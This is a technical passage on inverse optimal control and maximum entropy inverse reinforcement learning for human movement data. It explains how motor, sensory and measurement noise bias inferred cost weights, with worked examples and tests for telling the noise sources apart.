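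Different methods can also give different weights for the same person. Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* that all the methods agree if a recorded movement is exactly optimal. Noise and measurement error make the recording differ from every optimal movement, and each method selects a substitute differently. Trajectory fitting selects the nearest optimal movement, while an optimality-residual method may select one further away with quite different weights.

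In the bar-touching experiment of Berret and colleagues, joint acceleration made up 28 per cent of the inferred cost for the most typical participant, and jerk contributed little. If a second-order filter produced much of that 28 per cent, raising the cutoff should shrink it, and switching to a third-order filter should move some of it to jerk. The reaches were probably slow enough for the effect to be small, but repeating the analysis with a few different filters would test this.

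## Maximum entropy methods: noisy execution read as indifference

A maximum entropy method uses the scatter in a person's movements as evidence of what the person wants, while most inverse methods treat it as a nuisance. The method models people as choosing commands at random, with probability proportional to exp(−cost). A command with a much higher cost than the best one is therefore very unlikely, while one with a slightly higher cost is nearly as likely as the best. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, describe someone who acts more predictably "when the stakes are high" and more randomly when all the options are about equally good. If a person's movements vary a lot, the analyst concludes that the differences between the movements hardly matter to them, but motor noise also makes movements vary, whatever the person wants.

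Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the approach in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine learning term for much the same problem as inverse optimal control, with rewards in place of costs. The approach is still standard, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as a response to the problem that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

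### What the scatter adds in the running example

Completing the square in the cost of the running example gives

q(x + u)² + r u² = (q + r)(u + Lx)² + a term without u,

where L = q/(q + r) as before. The exponential of minus this expression is a Gaussian curve in u, so the command has

mean −Lx and variance 1/(2(q + r)).

The mean is the optimal command from the earlier sections, and it depends only on the ratio r/q. The variance depends on the sum q + r. An analyst who observes both can solve for q and r separately, which is impossible from average movements alone.

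Suppose a person always commands exactly −0.9x, and their muscles add execution noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres. The analyst takes the distance moved as the command and finds a variance of 0.01. That implies q + r = 50, so q is 45 and r is 5. For a second person with the same preferences and commands but noise of 0.2 centimetres, q + r is 12.5, with q at 11.25 and r at 1.25. The second person seems to care a quarter as much about both missing and effort.

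Noise affects the fitted weights because the method has to reproduce the recorded average of each term in the cost. If the displacements have a variance of 1 square centimetre, the squared distance left after a correction averages 0.02 square centimetres for the steadier person and 0.05 for the noisier one. The model can predict the noisier person's larger misses only if it puts a lower weight on squared distance.

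In one dimension this error is fairly harmless. The ratio r/q is still 1/9 for both people, so the analyst predicts their average movements correctly. The analyst goes wrong only by comparing the sizes of the weights and concluding that one person is less motivated.

### An arm that is noisier in one direction

The hand can now move both horizontally and vertically. The person cares equally about accuracy in each direction and corrects 90 per cent of any error, but their arm is twice as noisy vertically.

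| Direction | Execution noise (cm) | Inferred q + r | Inferred accuracy weight | Inferred effort weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 0.1 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Vertical | 0.2 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 1.25 |

The analyst reports that this person cares four times as much about horizontal accuracy as about vertical accuracy. Rescaling doesn't help, because the false ratio is now between two weights for the same person.

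It also leads to wrong predictions. Suppose the person's hand is 1 centimetre off horizontally but correct vertically, and they can use only one joint, which moves the hand equally far in both directions. Ignoring effort, someone who cares equally about the two directions would move the hand half a centimetre in each, leaving equal errors. The analyst would expect them to move it 0.8 centimetres in each.

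If analysts assume, as they often do, that effort has the same weight in every direction, no set of weights matches both the average corrections and the scatter. For displacements with a variance of 1 in each direction, the most probable weights make horizontal accuracy 2.2 times as important as vertical accuracy. The predicted gains are then 0.93 horizontally and 0.87 vertically, when both are really 0.90, so the noise distorts even the average movement that the model predicts.

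Real execution errors are often larger in one direction than in another. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, estimated the throwing errors of six professional baseball pitchers and found that most pitchers' throws varied more in height than from side to side. An analyst using a maximum entropy method could infer that pitchers care less about height. That may be partly true, since the strike zone is taller than it is wide, but the scatter alone cannot show how much of the difference reflects preference.

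### How a flat cost excuses a deviation

For a whole movement with many commands, the probability of a recorded movement depends on the cost of every movement the person could have made instead. Adding all of these up is usually impossible. Levine and Koltun avoid the sum by approximating the reward near the recorded movement with a quadratic. Let g be the gradient of the total reward with respect to the commands, H the matrix of its second derivatives (the Hessian), and d the number of command values. The log-likelihood of the recording is then approximately

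½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The gradient is zero at a peak of the reward, and H is negative definite near the peak, so the first term penalises distance from the peak. The penalty for a given distance is larger when the peak is steeper. The second term favours steep peaks, and without it the analyst could explain any movement by setting all the weights close to zero.

In the running example g = −2(q + r)(u + Lx) and H = −2(q + r). The approximation is exact there, and the log-likelihood is

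−(q + r)(u + Lx)² + ½ log 2(q + r) − ½ log 2π.

The table gives its value, without the final constant, for a single correction that misses the optimal command by various amounts.

| Deviation from the optimal command | q + r = 50 | q + r = 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| 1 mm | 1.80 | 1.48 |
| 2 mm | 0.30 | 1.11 |
| 3 mm | −2.20 | 0.48 |

The larger the deviations, the more the formula favours smaller weights, whether the person chose the deviations or a muscle twitch caused them.

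In one test, Levine and Koltun learned rewards from recordings of people driving a simulated car in an aggressive, evasive or tailgating style. The possible rewards included one for staying near the centre of the lane, so a driver with unsteady hands could look like one who didn't care about staying there. The test could not reveal this mistake because nobody knew the drivers' true preferences. Instead, they compared the behaviour the learned rewards produced with further recordings, on measures such as speed and time spent close behind other cars. Their formulation covers only deterministic dynamics, and they leave an extension to noisy dynamics for future work.

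### Noise that grows with the command

The variance 1/(2(q + r)) depends on neither x nor u. Straub and colleagues give the general result for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the same calculation yields both the feedback gain and the covariance of the random command. This covariance can change from one time step to the next, but at any given step it does not depend on the size of the command, whereas people's execution noise does.

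Suppose a person has motor noise of 5 per cent of the command and makes equal numbers of reaches from 2 and 10 centimetres. With q = 1 and r = 1/9, their gain is 0.898, and their moves scatter by 0.09 centimetres at the short distance and 0.45 at the long one. A maximum entropy model has to use the same scatter for both distances. The best single value is about 0.32 centimetres, which is more than three times the actual scatter of the short reaches and less than that of the long ones.

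An analyst who notices the misfit may fit the two distances separately, which gives q + r = 62 for the short reaches and 2.5 for the long ones. The fit is excellent, and the analyst concludes that people care 25 times as much about everything when the target is near. In general, the apparent concern falls with the square of the distance.

When the weights can change during a movement, noise can be mistaken for indifference in the same way. Noise grows with the size of the motor command, and commands are largest when the hand speeds up and brakes, so an analyst may wrongly conclude that people care less at those moments. Noise could explain some of the weight changes that Mehrdad and colleagues found in bar-touching, although nobody appears to have checked.

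The model also overestimates the effort weight as much as a method that ignores scatter does, because it infers r/q from a gain that signal-dependent noise has lowered. An analyst could use the scatter to correct this error, but the maximum entropy method uses it to set the scale of the weights.

### When the noise sets the price of effort

Path-integral control, a related family of methods, ties noise and effort together before any data come in. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, assumes that

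Σ = λR⁻¹,

where Σ is the covariance of the execution noise, R holds the effort weights in a cost of ½uᵀRu, and λ is a single positive number. Kappen had a mathematical reason for this. The equation for the future cost of each state, known as the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, is hard to solve because it contains the square of that cost's slope. If J is the future cost and one writes it as J = −λ log ψ, the noise term produces a second squared slope with the opposite sign. The two cancel exactly when Σ = λR⁻¹, which leaves a linear equation for ψ that a computer can solve by averaging over random paths. *The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) still lists this as a key condition.

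Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, brought the idea to the inverse problem. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain results.) In their continuous version the cost of a command is u²/(2σ²), where σ is the size of the noise. The effort weight is then

r = 1/(2σ²).

An analyst who measures the noise therefore knows the effort weight without observing any reaches. For a single step of unit length, noise of 0.1 gives an effort weight of 50 and noise of 0.2 gives 12.5. Only the state cost is left to infer, which is a large part of why Dvijotham and Todorov can recover a unique cost, whereas an ordinary inverse problem has many answers. This also allows a much faster computation that never solves the forward problem. But the uniqueness comes from an assumption about effort and is not evidence that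 people's effort weights follow the formula.

They acknowledge that the link is "unusual" and reply that scaling the state cost can compensate for it. This is correct when there is only one noise level. A gain of 0.9 gives a state weight of 450 in the first case and 112.5 in the second, so the ratio of effort weight to state weight is 1/9 in both. Kappen likewise notes that a suitable λ always exists in one dimension. In two dimensions, the link fixes the ratio between the effort weights. For the arm that is twice as noisy vertically, horizontal effort must have four times the weight of vertical effort. If both gains are 0.9, horizontal accuracy must also have four times the weight of vertical accuracy.

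Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, defend the link as reasonable because noisier controls need more "control authority". This makes sense for an engineer who chooses a machine's costs and wants strong corrections where disturbances are large, but it is doubtful as a description of people. If the target is round, so that accuracy matters equally in both directions, and the vertical gain is 0.9, the link implies a horizontal gain of 0.69, with the person correcting more strongly in the noisier direction. But signal-dependent noise gives people a reason to use smaller commands where they are noisier.

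The finger-pressing experiment by O'Sullivan and colleagues is a rough test of the path-integral assumption that effort weights are inversely proportional to noise variance. Under that assumption, the steady right index finger should supply only 21 per cent of the force when paired with the left little finger, but people shared the force fairly evenly. The test is rough because path-integral methods also assume noise of constant size, and finger noise grows with force.

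Aghasadeghi and Bretl tested their method on a simulated point moving in two dimensions. They generated one optimal movement and recovered the weights on six features of the point's position, with the weight on effort known in advance. They describe the results as preliminary, and the test doesn't address whether the method reads noisy execution as indifference.

### The defence that maximum entropy is neutral

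Supporters of maximum entropy say that the analyst doesn't know where the randomness comes from and should add as few assumptions as possible. Many distributions of movements reproduce the recorded averages, such as the average squared miss and the average squared command. The one with the highest entropy, a measure of spread, assumes nothing beyond those averages, and it has the exponential form. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) calls the result "the least biased explanation of the data". Supporters don't usually claim that people draw their commands from an exponential distribution.

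*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the theorem behind maximum entropy prediction as a game in which an opponent may choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data. Against this opponent, the analyst who predicts with the maximum entropy distribution has the smallest expected log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what happens.

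The theorem is about predicting movements. To infer preferences from it, the analyst must also assume that the recorded averages are all they know about the variation, and that the weights which reproduce those averages are the person's own. The averages include squared misses caused by the muscles, so those misses also affect the weights. A model can therefore predict how often someone will miss by 2 millimetres and still be wrong about how much they mind. Straub and colleagues also point out that researchers can describe sensory and motor noise quantitatively, so execution noise is not wholly unknown. An analyst who ignores these measurements does not assume less than one who uses them.

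Dvijotham and Todorov also showed that the method gives the same probabilities as a specific control problem. In that problem, the body, if left alone, is equally likely to go to any reachable state, and the person is penalized for every departure from this random motion. Under this model, someone whose movements scatter must have decided that more precision wasn't worth the added penalty. But an arm that isn't pushed does not wander at random, and they consider the assumption particularly problematic for physical systems.

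A later version of the method handles noise in the world better. If the outcome of an action is random, ordinary entropy counts that randomness as well as the person's, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the model then gets "bonus entropy" for heading to places where outcomes are unpredictable. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey instead proposed causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of each action given what has happened so far. An analyst who knows the noise and the commands can then put execution noise in the dynamics. If the analyst treats the distance moved as the command, the execution noise is again counted as randomness in the person's choices. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) shows that the guarantee about log loss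 also takes a different form when the dynamics assumed for the learner differ from the demonstrator's.

### Noise in choosing and noise in executing

The exponential rule is more plausible for variation that arises before the motor command. A person with little time to plan may pick any aim point that is good enough, and will probably be less careful when the options are nearly equal. In that case the scatter is some evidence about preferences.

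Nieves-Rivera and Archibald model both kinds of variation in a game of darts. A player picks a target with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected score, given how accurately they throw, and execution noise then moves the dart. In the running example the variances add up:

total variance = 1/(2(q + r)) + variance of the execution noise.

Suppose moves have a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres, and so a variance of 0.04, of which 0.03 comes from motor noise and 0.01 from choice. The correct value of q + r is then 1/(2 × 0.01), or 50. An analyst who attributes all the variance to choice gets 1/(2 × 0.04), or 12.5.

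Changing the stakes could show which kind of noise dominates. For someone with inferred weights of q = 45 and r = 5, the maximum entropy model predicts that making accuracy ten times as important will reduce the scatter from 0.1 to 0.033 centimetres. If the scatter is execution noise of constant size, it will stay at 0.1 centimetres. The test is imperfect because people can steady a hand somewhat by tensing opposing muscles, so execution noise may also shrink a little when more is at stake.

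Separating the two also requires modelling the shape of the execution noise correctly. In Nieves-Rivera and Archibald's simulations, an older method that assumed equal noise in all directions estimated the noise well for players with roughly symmetric errors but badly for the others, even after 100 throws. The older and newer methods also gave very different estimates for real pitchers. If Jacob deGrom aimed a fastball at the exact middle of the strike zone, the older method estimated a 54 per cent chance that it would land in the zone and the newer one estimated 98 per cent, though the true figure is unknown. Both methods require a known or estimated reward for each location, which an analyst in inverse optimal control is trying to find.

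### What a fitted temperature repairs

Many versions of the method include a temperature T, which sets how random the person is overall. The probability becomes proportional to exp(−cost/T), and the variance in the running example becomes T/(2(q + r)). The data determine only the ratio of the cost to T, so the analyst can set q to 1 and fit T and r. Noise of 0.1 centimetres then gives T = 0.022, and noise of 0.2 centimetres gives T = 0.089. The effort weight r is 0.111 in both cases, so the method infers the same preferences for the steadier and the noisier person.

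Fixing both q and T is a mistake, though. With q = 1 and T = 1, the correct effort weight of 0.111 implies a scatter of 0.67 centimetres, far more than the 0.1 centimetres in the data. A higher effort weight implies less scatter, so the fitting procedure raises the weight to match the person's precision. With displacements of variance 1, the most probable effort weight is 0.45, about four times the true value.

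Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result. If the true behaviour follows the maximum causal entropy model but with a different temperature from the one the analyst assumed, the inferred reward is the true reward multiplied by a positive number, so it still ranks all policies correctly. They also prove that the temperature is the only thing the analyst can get wrong without losing this guarantee.

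If an arm is noisier vertically than horizontally, a single temperature can't fit both noise levels without changing the inferred weights. The analyst could use a separate temperature for each direction, but could then no longer infer from the scatter whether the person cares more about horizontal or vertical accuracy. That is appropriate if all the scatter comes from the muscles. The analyst could infer this preference from the average corrections only with a further assumption, such as that effort counts equally in both directions. A temperature also can't account for the caution that signal-dependent noise causes, because it changes the spread of the commands but not their mean.

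Nieves-Rivera and Archibald note that one can treat execution noise as part of the dynamics, which then differ from person to person. An analyst who leaves out the noise is then using the wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that for the standard models any error in the dynamics, however small, can lead the analyst to infer a reward almost unrelated to the true one. This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, including those that depend arbitrarily on where each action leads. Most inverse optimal control uses a handful of weights on fixed features, which rules out most of these functions. In the running example, a small amount of signal-dependent noise causes only a small error.

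## Telling execution noise from measurement noise in the data

To correct for noise, an analyst has to know where it came from. In the earlier example, moves from 10 centimetres averaged 8.33 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The effort weight is 0.111 if the scatter comes from muscles whose noise grows with the command, but 0.201 if it comes from a very poor tracking device. Single moves look the same in both cases, but what happens after an error differs.

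### What an error leaves behind

If a muscle twitch pushes the hand 1 centimetre off course, a person with gain L removes a fraction L of the remaining error at each step. If the camera instead misreads the position by 1 centimetre, there is nothing to correct, and the next reading is right. The table shows how far the recording departs from the expected path, in centimetres.

| Source of the error | At once | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later |
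|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscles, L = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Muscles, L = 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Camera | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who corrects strongly wipes out the evidence, so at a gain of 0.9 a twitch looks much like a camera error.

The same contrast holds for a body with many state variables. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, write the recording at step t as

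y(t) = (A − BL)ᵗ⁻¹x(1) + Σₖ (A − BL)ᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏw(k) + v(t),

where w(k) is the execution noise at step k, v(t) is the measurement noise, and the sum runs over all earlier steps. Every past execution error is still in the sum, multiplied by A − BL once for each step since. A measurement error appears in one reading only.

### What least squares assumes

A trajectory-fitting method usually picks the weights whose optimal trajectory, x*, has the smallest squared distance from the recording. Suppose each reading is x*(t) plus an independent Gaussian error with variance σ². The probability of the whole recording is then a product of terms proportional to

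exp(−(y(t) − x*(t))²/2σ²),

and its logarithm is a constant minus the sum of squared distances divided by 2σ². The weights with the smallest sum therefore make the recording most probable, which means that least squares is maximum likelihood. *Collocation-Based Output-Error Method for Aircraft System Identification* (2019) relies on the same independence assumption when fitting models of aircraft. The assumption suits a camera whose errors do not last. It fails for execution noise, because one twitch shifts several readings.

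Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, prove that least squares converges to the true state weights as the number of recordings grows, even if the errors are not Gaussian. But their proof assumes that the analyst knows the exact starting state and that all the noise is in the recording.

In a linear system, execution noise of constant size leaves the average movement unchanged, so enough repetitions from the same start still lead to the right weights. The analyst will be too confident in them, though. Lambert, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models*, write that the assumption of independent Gaussian errors is "so widespread that it is typically stated without justification". They work out its effect in a simple case, where the analyst estimates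 a constant position from scattered readings. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of ρ, which fades geometrically as the readings get further apart, the true variance of the estimate is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the variance the analyst calculates by assuming independence. For a hand with a gain of 0.5 and a perfect camera, ρ is 0.5 and the factor is 3.

In nonlinear systems, however, averaging over repetitions may not remove the effect of noise. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, give the example of an output (u + w)², where u is the known input and w is noise that averages zero. The average output is u² plus the variance of w.

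Least squares also fails when someone holds their hand on a target. The optimal trajectory is to stay there whatever the weights, so an analyst who fits that trajectory counts every deviation as error and learns nothing about the gain, which could have been estimated from how quickly the deviations shrank.

Engineers have long distinguished execution noise from measurement noise in system identification, which builds models of machines and other systems from recorded data. *Parallel Training Considered Harmful?* (2017) calls an error that affects the dynamics an equation error, and one that affects only the measured values an output error. Trajectory fitting is an output-error method, because it computes the whole movement from its starting point and attributes every deviation to measurement error. Regressing each position on the previous one is an equation-error method, because it treats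 the recorded positions as exact and puts all the error in the step between them.

Schoukens and Ljung advise matching the model to the dominant noise. When measurement noise dominates, they recommend a simulation model, which computes the output from the inputs alone. When noise in the process itself dominates, they favour a prediction model, which also uses past measurements of the output. The prediction model is more convenient to fit because, as *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) points out, its regression has a closed-form solution and the simulation model's output-error fit does not. Recordings of people usually contain both kinds of noise, in which case neither method's assumptions hold.

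### The autocovariance test

An analyst can sometimes separate the noises by comparing readings taken at different delays. In the running example with execution noise of constant size, the next position is

x′ = (1 − L)x + ξ,

where ξ is the execution noise, and the camera records y = x + m. Let the person stay at the task long enough for the positions to settle at a variance of 1 square centimetre, and let the camera's errors have a variance of 0.1.

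The autocovariance at lag k is the average product of two readings k steps apart, each measured from the mean. At lag 0 it is the variance of the readings, 1 + 0.1. At lag 1 it is 1 − L, because the new execution noise and both camera errors are unrelated to everything else and so average out of the product. Each further step multiplies it by 1 − L, so at lag 2 it is (1 − L)².

| | L = 0.5 | L = 0.9 |
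|---|---|---|
| Lag 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Lag 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Lag 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Lag 1 divided by lag 0 | 0.4545 | 0.0909 |
| Lag 2 divided by lag 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Ordinary regression estimates 1 − L by dividing lag 1 by lag 0. The result is too low because the camera's errors inflate lag 0. The errors do not affect the other lags, so dividing lag 2 by lag 1 gives 1 − L exactly. At L = 0.5, this leads to the correct effort weight of 1, whereas the regression leads to 0.83. The analyst can also find the variance of the camera's errors. Squaring lag 1 and then dividing by lag 2 gives the true variance of the positions, 1, and subtracting that from the measured variance of 1.1 leaves an error variance of 0.1.

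Psychologists face the same problem when they study how long moods last. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, explain that ordinary regression estimates persistence at 1 − λ times its true value, where λ is measurement error's share of the total variance. In the daily mood reports of eight women, they estimated that share at roughly 30 to 50 per cent, depending on the person. Regression would therefore give estimates of only 50 to 70 per cent of the true persistence.

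The test is weak for people who correct strongly. At L = 0.9, the lag-2 value is 0.01, while the standard error of its estimate is about 1.1/√n for n samples. Reducing the standard error to 0.01, the size of the value itself, takes roughly 12,000 samples. Even then, the estimated gain is 0.9 ± 0.1, which is consistent with an effort weight anywhere from 0 to 0.25. At L = 0.5, fewer than 40 samples give the same relative precision for the lag-2 value.

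Accepting the bias can therefore be better. At L = 0.9, the regression gives an effort weight of 0.10 instead of 0.111, which is a small bias. By my calculation, the exact ratio has a smaller mean squared error than the regression only after about 1.4 million samples, compared with about 1,400 when L = 0.5. For someone who doesn't mind effort, L is 1 and the test can't work at any sample size. The correlations at both later lags are then zero and, as Schuurman and colleagues note, an error that carries over can't be distinguished from one that does not.

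Fitting both noises at once by maximum likelihood uses all the lags, but it can also give poor estimates. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016), in *State-space models’ dirty little secrets*, simulated series of 100 samples in which 70 per cent of each deviation carried over to the next step (a gain of 0.3). In 29.6 per cent of the simulations, the error in the estimated positions was more than 50 per cent larger than with the true parameters. Most of these large errors arose when measurement noise was larger than process noise, which is when an analyst most needs to separate the two. Lengthening the series to 500 samples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

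Researchers ran into this problem while studying how much energy polar bears spend. The bears walk on drifting ice, so the researchers had to separate each bear's own walking from the recorded drift, which contained large errors. For three of the 15 bears, the fitted model estimated the drift errors as almost zero. The model therefore attributed the errors to walking, and the estimated distances for these bears came out towards the high end of the range. The near-zero estimates were also the clue that something was wrong, since there was no obvious reason for the drift to have been measured more accurately for these three bears.

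### How long an error lasts

The autocovariance test sorts errors by how long they last, which is only a rough guide to their source. If the arm recovers from a twitch before the next sample, the test counts the twitch as measurement noise. Schuurman and colleagues give the example of a snack that affects someone's concentration from one minute to the next but not from one day to the next. How the snack's effect is classified therefore depends on how often the researcher asks about concentration.

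Sampling faster makes execution errors easier to recognise because most of each error is still there at the next sample. Someone who smoothly removes 90 per cent of an error over a second removes only about 21 per cent of what is left in each tenth of a second. But many instruments respond slowly, and Lambert and colleagues warn that readings taken close together then share much of their error. Suppose the camera's errors have a correlation of 0.5 at one step and 0.25 at two. At L = 0.9, the lag-1 autocovariance rises from 0.1 to 0.15 and the lag-2 autocovariance from 0.01 to 0.035. Their ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.23, and the inferred effort weight is 0.30, nearly three times the true value. A smoothing filter causes the same problem, so the analyst should apply the test to the raw recording.

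*Debiasing Continuous-time Nonlinear Autoregressions* (2025) notes that faster sampling does not automatically remove the bias that measurement noise causes in an ordinary regression, so the estimator has to be designed to cancel it.

A correlation near zero does not prove that the scatter is measurement noise. Van Beers, van der Meer and Veerman (2013), in *What Autocorrelation Tells Us about Motor Variability*, asked eight expert darts players to make 180 throws at the bullseye. The correlation between the landing points of successive throws averaged 0.005. The players' aim may never have changed, in which case all the scatter was execution noise. Or they may have corrected each miss by the amount that minimises scatter, which in the paper's model makes the correlation exactly zero.

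An earlier reaching experiment had distinguished these explanations by secretly showing people only half of each error. The correlation rose, which would not have happened if people had been ignoring their errors. Van Beers and colleagues think dart players don't ignore their errors either, partly because experts throw worse when they can't see where their darts land. The beginners' correlation averaged −0.086, a sign that they were correcting too much.

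### Checks that need an experiment

Several other kinds of evidence can help, and each works by holding one noise still or changing it by a known amount.

| Check | What it separates | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials from a fixed start | Scatter that builds up during the movement from scatter already there at the start | A start that varies from trial to trial |
| Recording a motionless object | Camera error from everything the person does | Errors that occur only during movement |
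| Comparing slow and fast movements | Noise that grows with the command from constant camera error | Camera errors that also grow with speed |
| Pushing the hand by a known amount | The person's correction from all random error | A push the person did not expect |
| Adding a second sensor | Errors peculiar to one instrument from real movement | Errors the instruments share |

Repeated trials work best if something holds the hand in place before it moves. With L = 0.5, the variance across trials is then 0.1 at the start, when only camera error contributes, and rises to 0.85 after one step and 1.04 after two as execution noise builds up. Repeated trials also help expose a faulty model. If the analyst has the wrong mass for the arm, the resulting deviations last from step to step, as execution errors do, but they recur in every trial, so averaging across trials does not remove them.

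Recording a motionless object takes little effort and is surprisingly effective. If the recording shows that the camera's variance is 0.1, the analyst can subtract this from the lag-0 autocovariance and divide the lag-1 autocovariance by the result. At L = 0.9, this method needs about 120 samples to match the precision that the lag-2 test reached with 12,000. In simulations by Auger-Méthé and colleagues, supplying the true measurement error cut the share of bad results from 29.6 to 5.0 per cent.

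However, recording a marker on a table misses some measurement error, because the marker does not slip over skin and timing errors do not affect it. If a camera's clock is off by a millisecond, a hand moving at 1 metre per second will appear a millimetre out of place. This error grows with speed, so it can also confuse a comparison of slow and fast movements. Timing error and execution noise should peak at different moments, since timing matters most when the hand is fastest, whereas the largest motor commands come as it speeds up and brakes.

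If two cameras have unrelated errors, the covariance of their simultaneous readings is the true variance of the position, 1, even though the variance of each camera's readings is 1.1. Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite evidence from wildlife surveys that repeating each count can be more useful than extending the survey. But if both cameras track the same marker and it slips, their readings will share the resulting error.

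A push produces an error much larger than the noise. If a robot displaces the hand by 10 centimetres and the gain L is 0.9, the next position averages 1 centimetre from the target. With noise of constant size, 110 pushes are enough to estimate L with a standard error of 0.01. Pushing the hand removes the camera's bias, but people with noisy senses correct an unexpected push too weakly, as they do with the unannounced shifts described earlier.

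### Why sensor noise can pass for execution noise

None of these checks separates a muscle error from a sensory error that the person acts on. Suppose the person's senses report x + s, where s is the sensor noise, and the person takes the report at face value. The command is −L(x + s), and the next position is

x′ = x − L(x + s) + ξ = (1 − L)x + (ξ − Ls).

Sensory error enters the same bracket as execution noise because it also moves the hand and carries over to the next step, and the person corrects it. At L = 0.9, execution noise with variance 0.99 and perfect senses produce the same recordings as execution noise with variance 0.585 and sensor noise with variance 0.5. A better camera could not distinguish the two cases, because it would only show the same movement more clearly. Random variation in the command itself, whether careless or deliberate, enters the bracket too.

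A person who combines their senses with a memory of earlier commands leaves slightly different traces, as the example of Anna and Ben showed, but they may be too faint to use. Karg and colleagues also fitted their model to a simulated reach in which noise grew with the signal. They recovered the size of the command-dependent noise to within 3 per cent but overestimated one of the sensor noises by a factor of nearly 700. The data contained no camera error, so a better recording would not have helped.

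An analyst who counts sensor noise as muscle noise can therefore understate the effort weight, as in the earlier example of someone who misjudges distances. Even methods designed for noisy data can leave this problem to the analyst. Zhang and Ringh (2022) prove in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* that their estimator converges to the true weights when both execution and measurement noise are present. However, they assume that the analyst knows both covariances beforehand and that the mover sees the state exactly.

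## Errors-in-variables methods for noisy recordings

Inserting the recording directly into the optimality conditions can give the wrong preferences, even when the analyst knows that most of the scatter comes from the camera. In the copying task, doing so hid nearly all of the person's preference for smoothness, and more data did not help. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem, a regression whose explanatory variables contain errors. Several groups have adapted the statisticians' remedies to inverse optimal control.

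### Optimality as a regression

In the running example, the best command satisfies q(x + u) + r u = 0. The left-hand side is a row of numbers multiplied by a column of weights:

[x + u, u] (q, r)ᵀ = 0.

From 10 centimetres away the best command is −9, so the row is [1, −9], and q must be nine times r.

Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, write the condition for a whole movement in the same form:

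J(U)β = 0.

Here U stacks all the commands of the movement, and the known dynamics determine the states from U and the starting position. The matrix J(U) contains the derivatives of each cost term and each limit on the movement with respect to each command. The column β contains the cost weights and the multipliers. Each limit's multiplier is the rate at which the cost would fall if that limit were loosened, and it is zero when the movement doesn't reach the limit.

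Ordinary least squares assumes that the errors are on the right-hand side of the regression. Here the right-hand side is exactly zero, and every error in the recorded commands enters J(U). Suppose the person commands −9 on every trial, but the recording adds an error with mean zero and variance s. With q fixed at 1, the least-squares estimate of the effort weight converges to (9 − s)/(81 + s) instead of the true value, 1/9.

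| Noise in the recorded command | Standard deviation (cm) | Inferred effort weight | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.111 | none |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.108 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.100 | 10% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.068 | 38% |

Doubling the noise roughly quadruples the bias, so the method can look reliable on clean data and then fail on data that are only a little noisier.

### Why more demonstrations don't help

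Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) proved in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* that optimality-residual methods are inconsistent. Their setting extends beyond movement to anyone who repeatedly solves a convex problem, such as a homeowner who sets the air conditioner each day after seeing the electricity price and the weather forecast. The analyst knows what the homeowner saw, records the settings with some error, and wants to infer how the homeowner weighs comfort against energy use.

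As the data grow, an estimator's weights can converge to the wrong values, and its predictions can stay worse than the best the model allows. Aswani and colleagues show that the method of Keshavarz and colleagues has both faults, as does a similar method based on variational inequalities, another way of writing the conditions for an optimum. The second fault matters even to an analyst who cares only about prediction, because the wrong weights predict worse than the right ones.

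They explain that these methods minimise the wrong kind of error. Noise shifts the recorded decisions, but the methods measure how far from optimal those decisions look. In the running example, a recording error n changes x + u + r u by (1 + r)n, so the average square of that expression is

(1 − 9r)² + (1 + r)²s.

The first term is smallest at the true weight of 1/9. The second grows with r, because a given recording error looks like a worse mistake in someone who minds effort more. Least squares therefore gives an effort weight below the true one.

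Despite the theorem, the method works on some problems. If the only unknown is the point someone is aiming at, each recording error adds the same amount to the misfit whatever point the analyst guesses, and the method correctly estimates the point as the average of the recordings. The bias arises when errors multiply an unknown weight, as they usually do in inverse optimal control.

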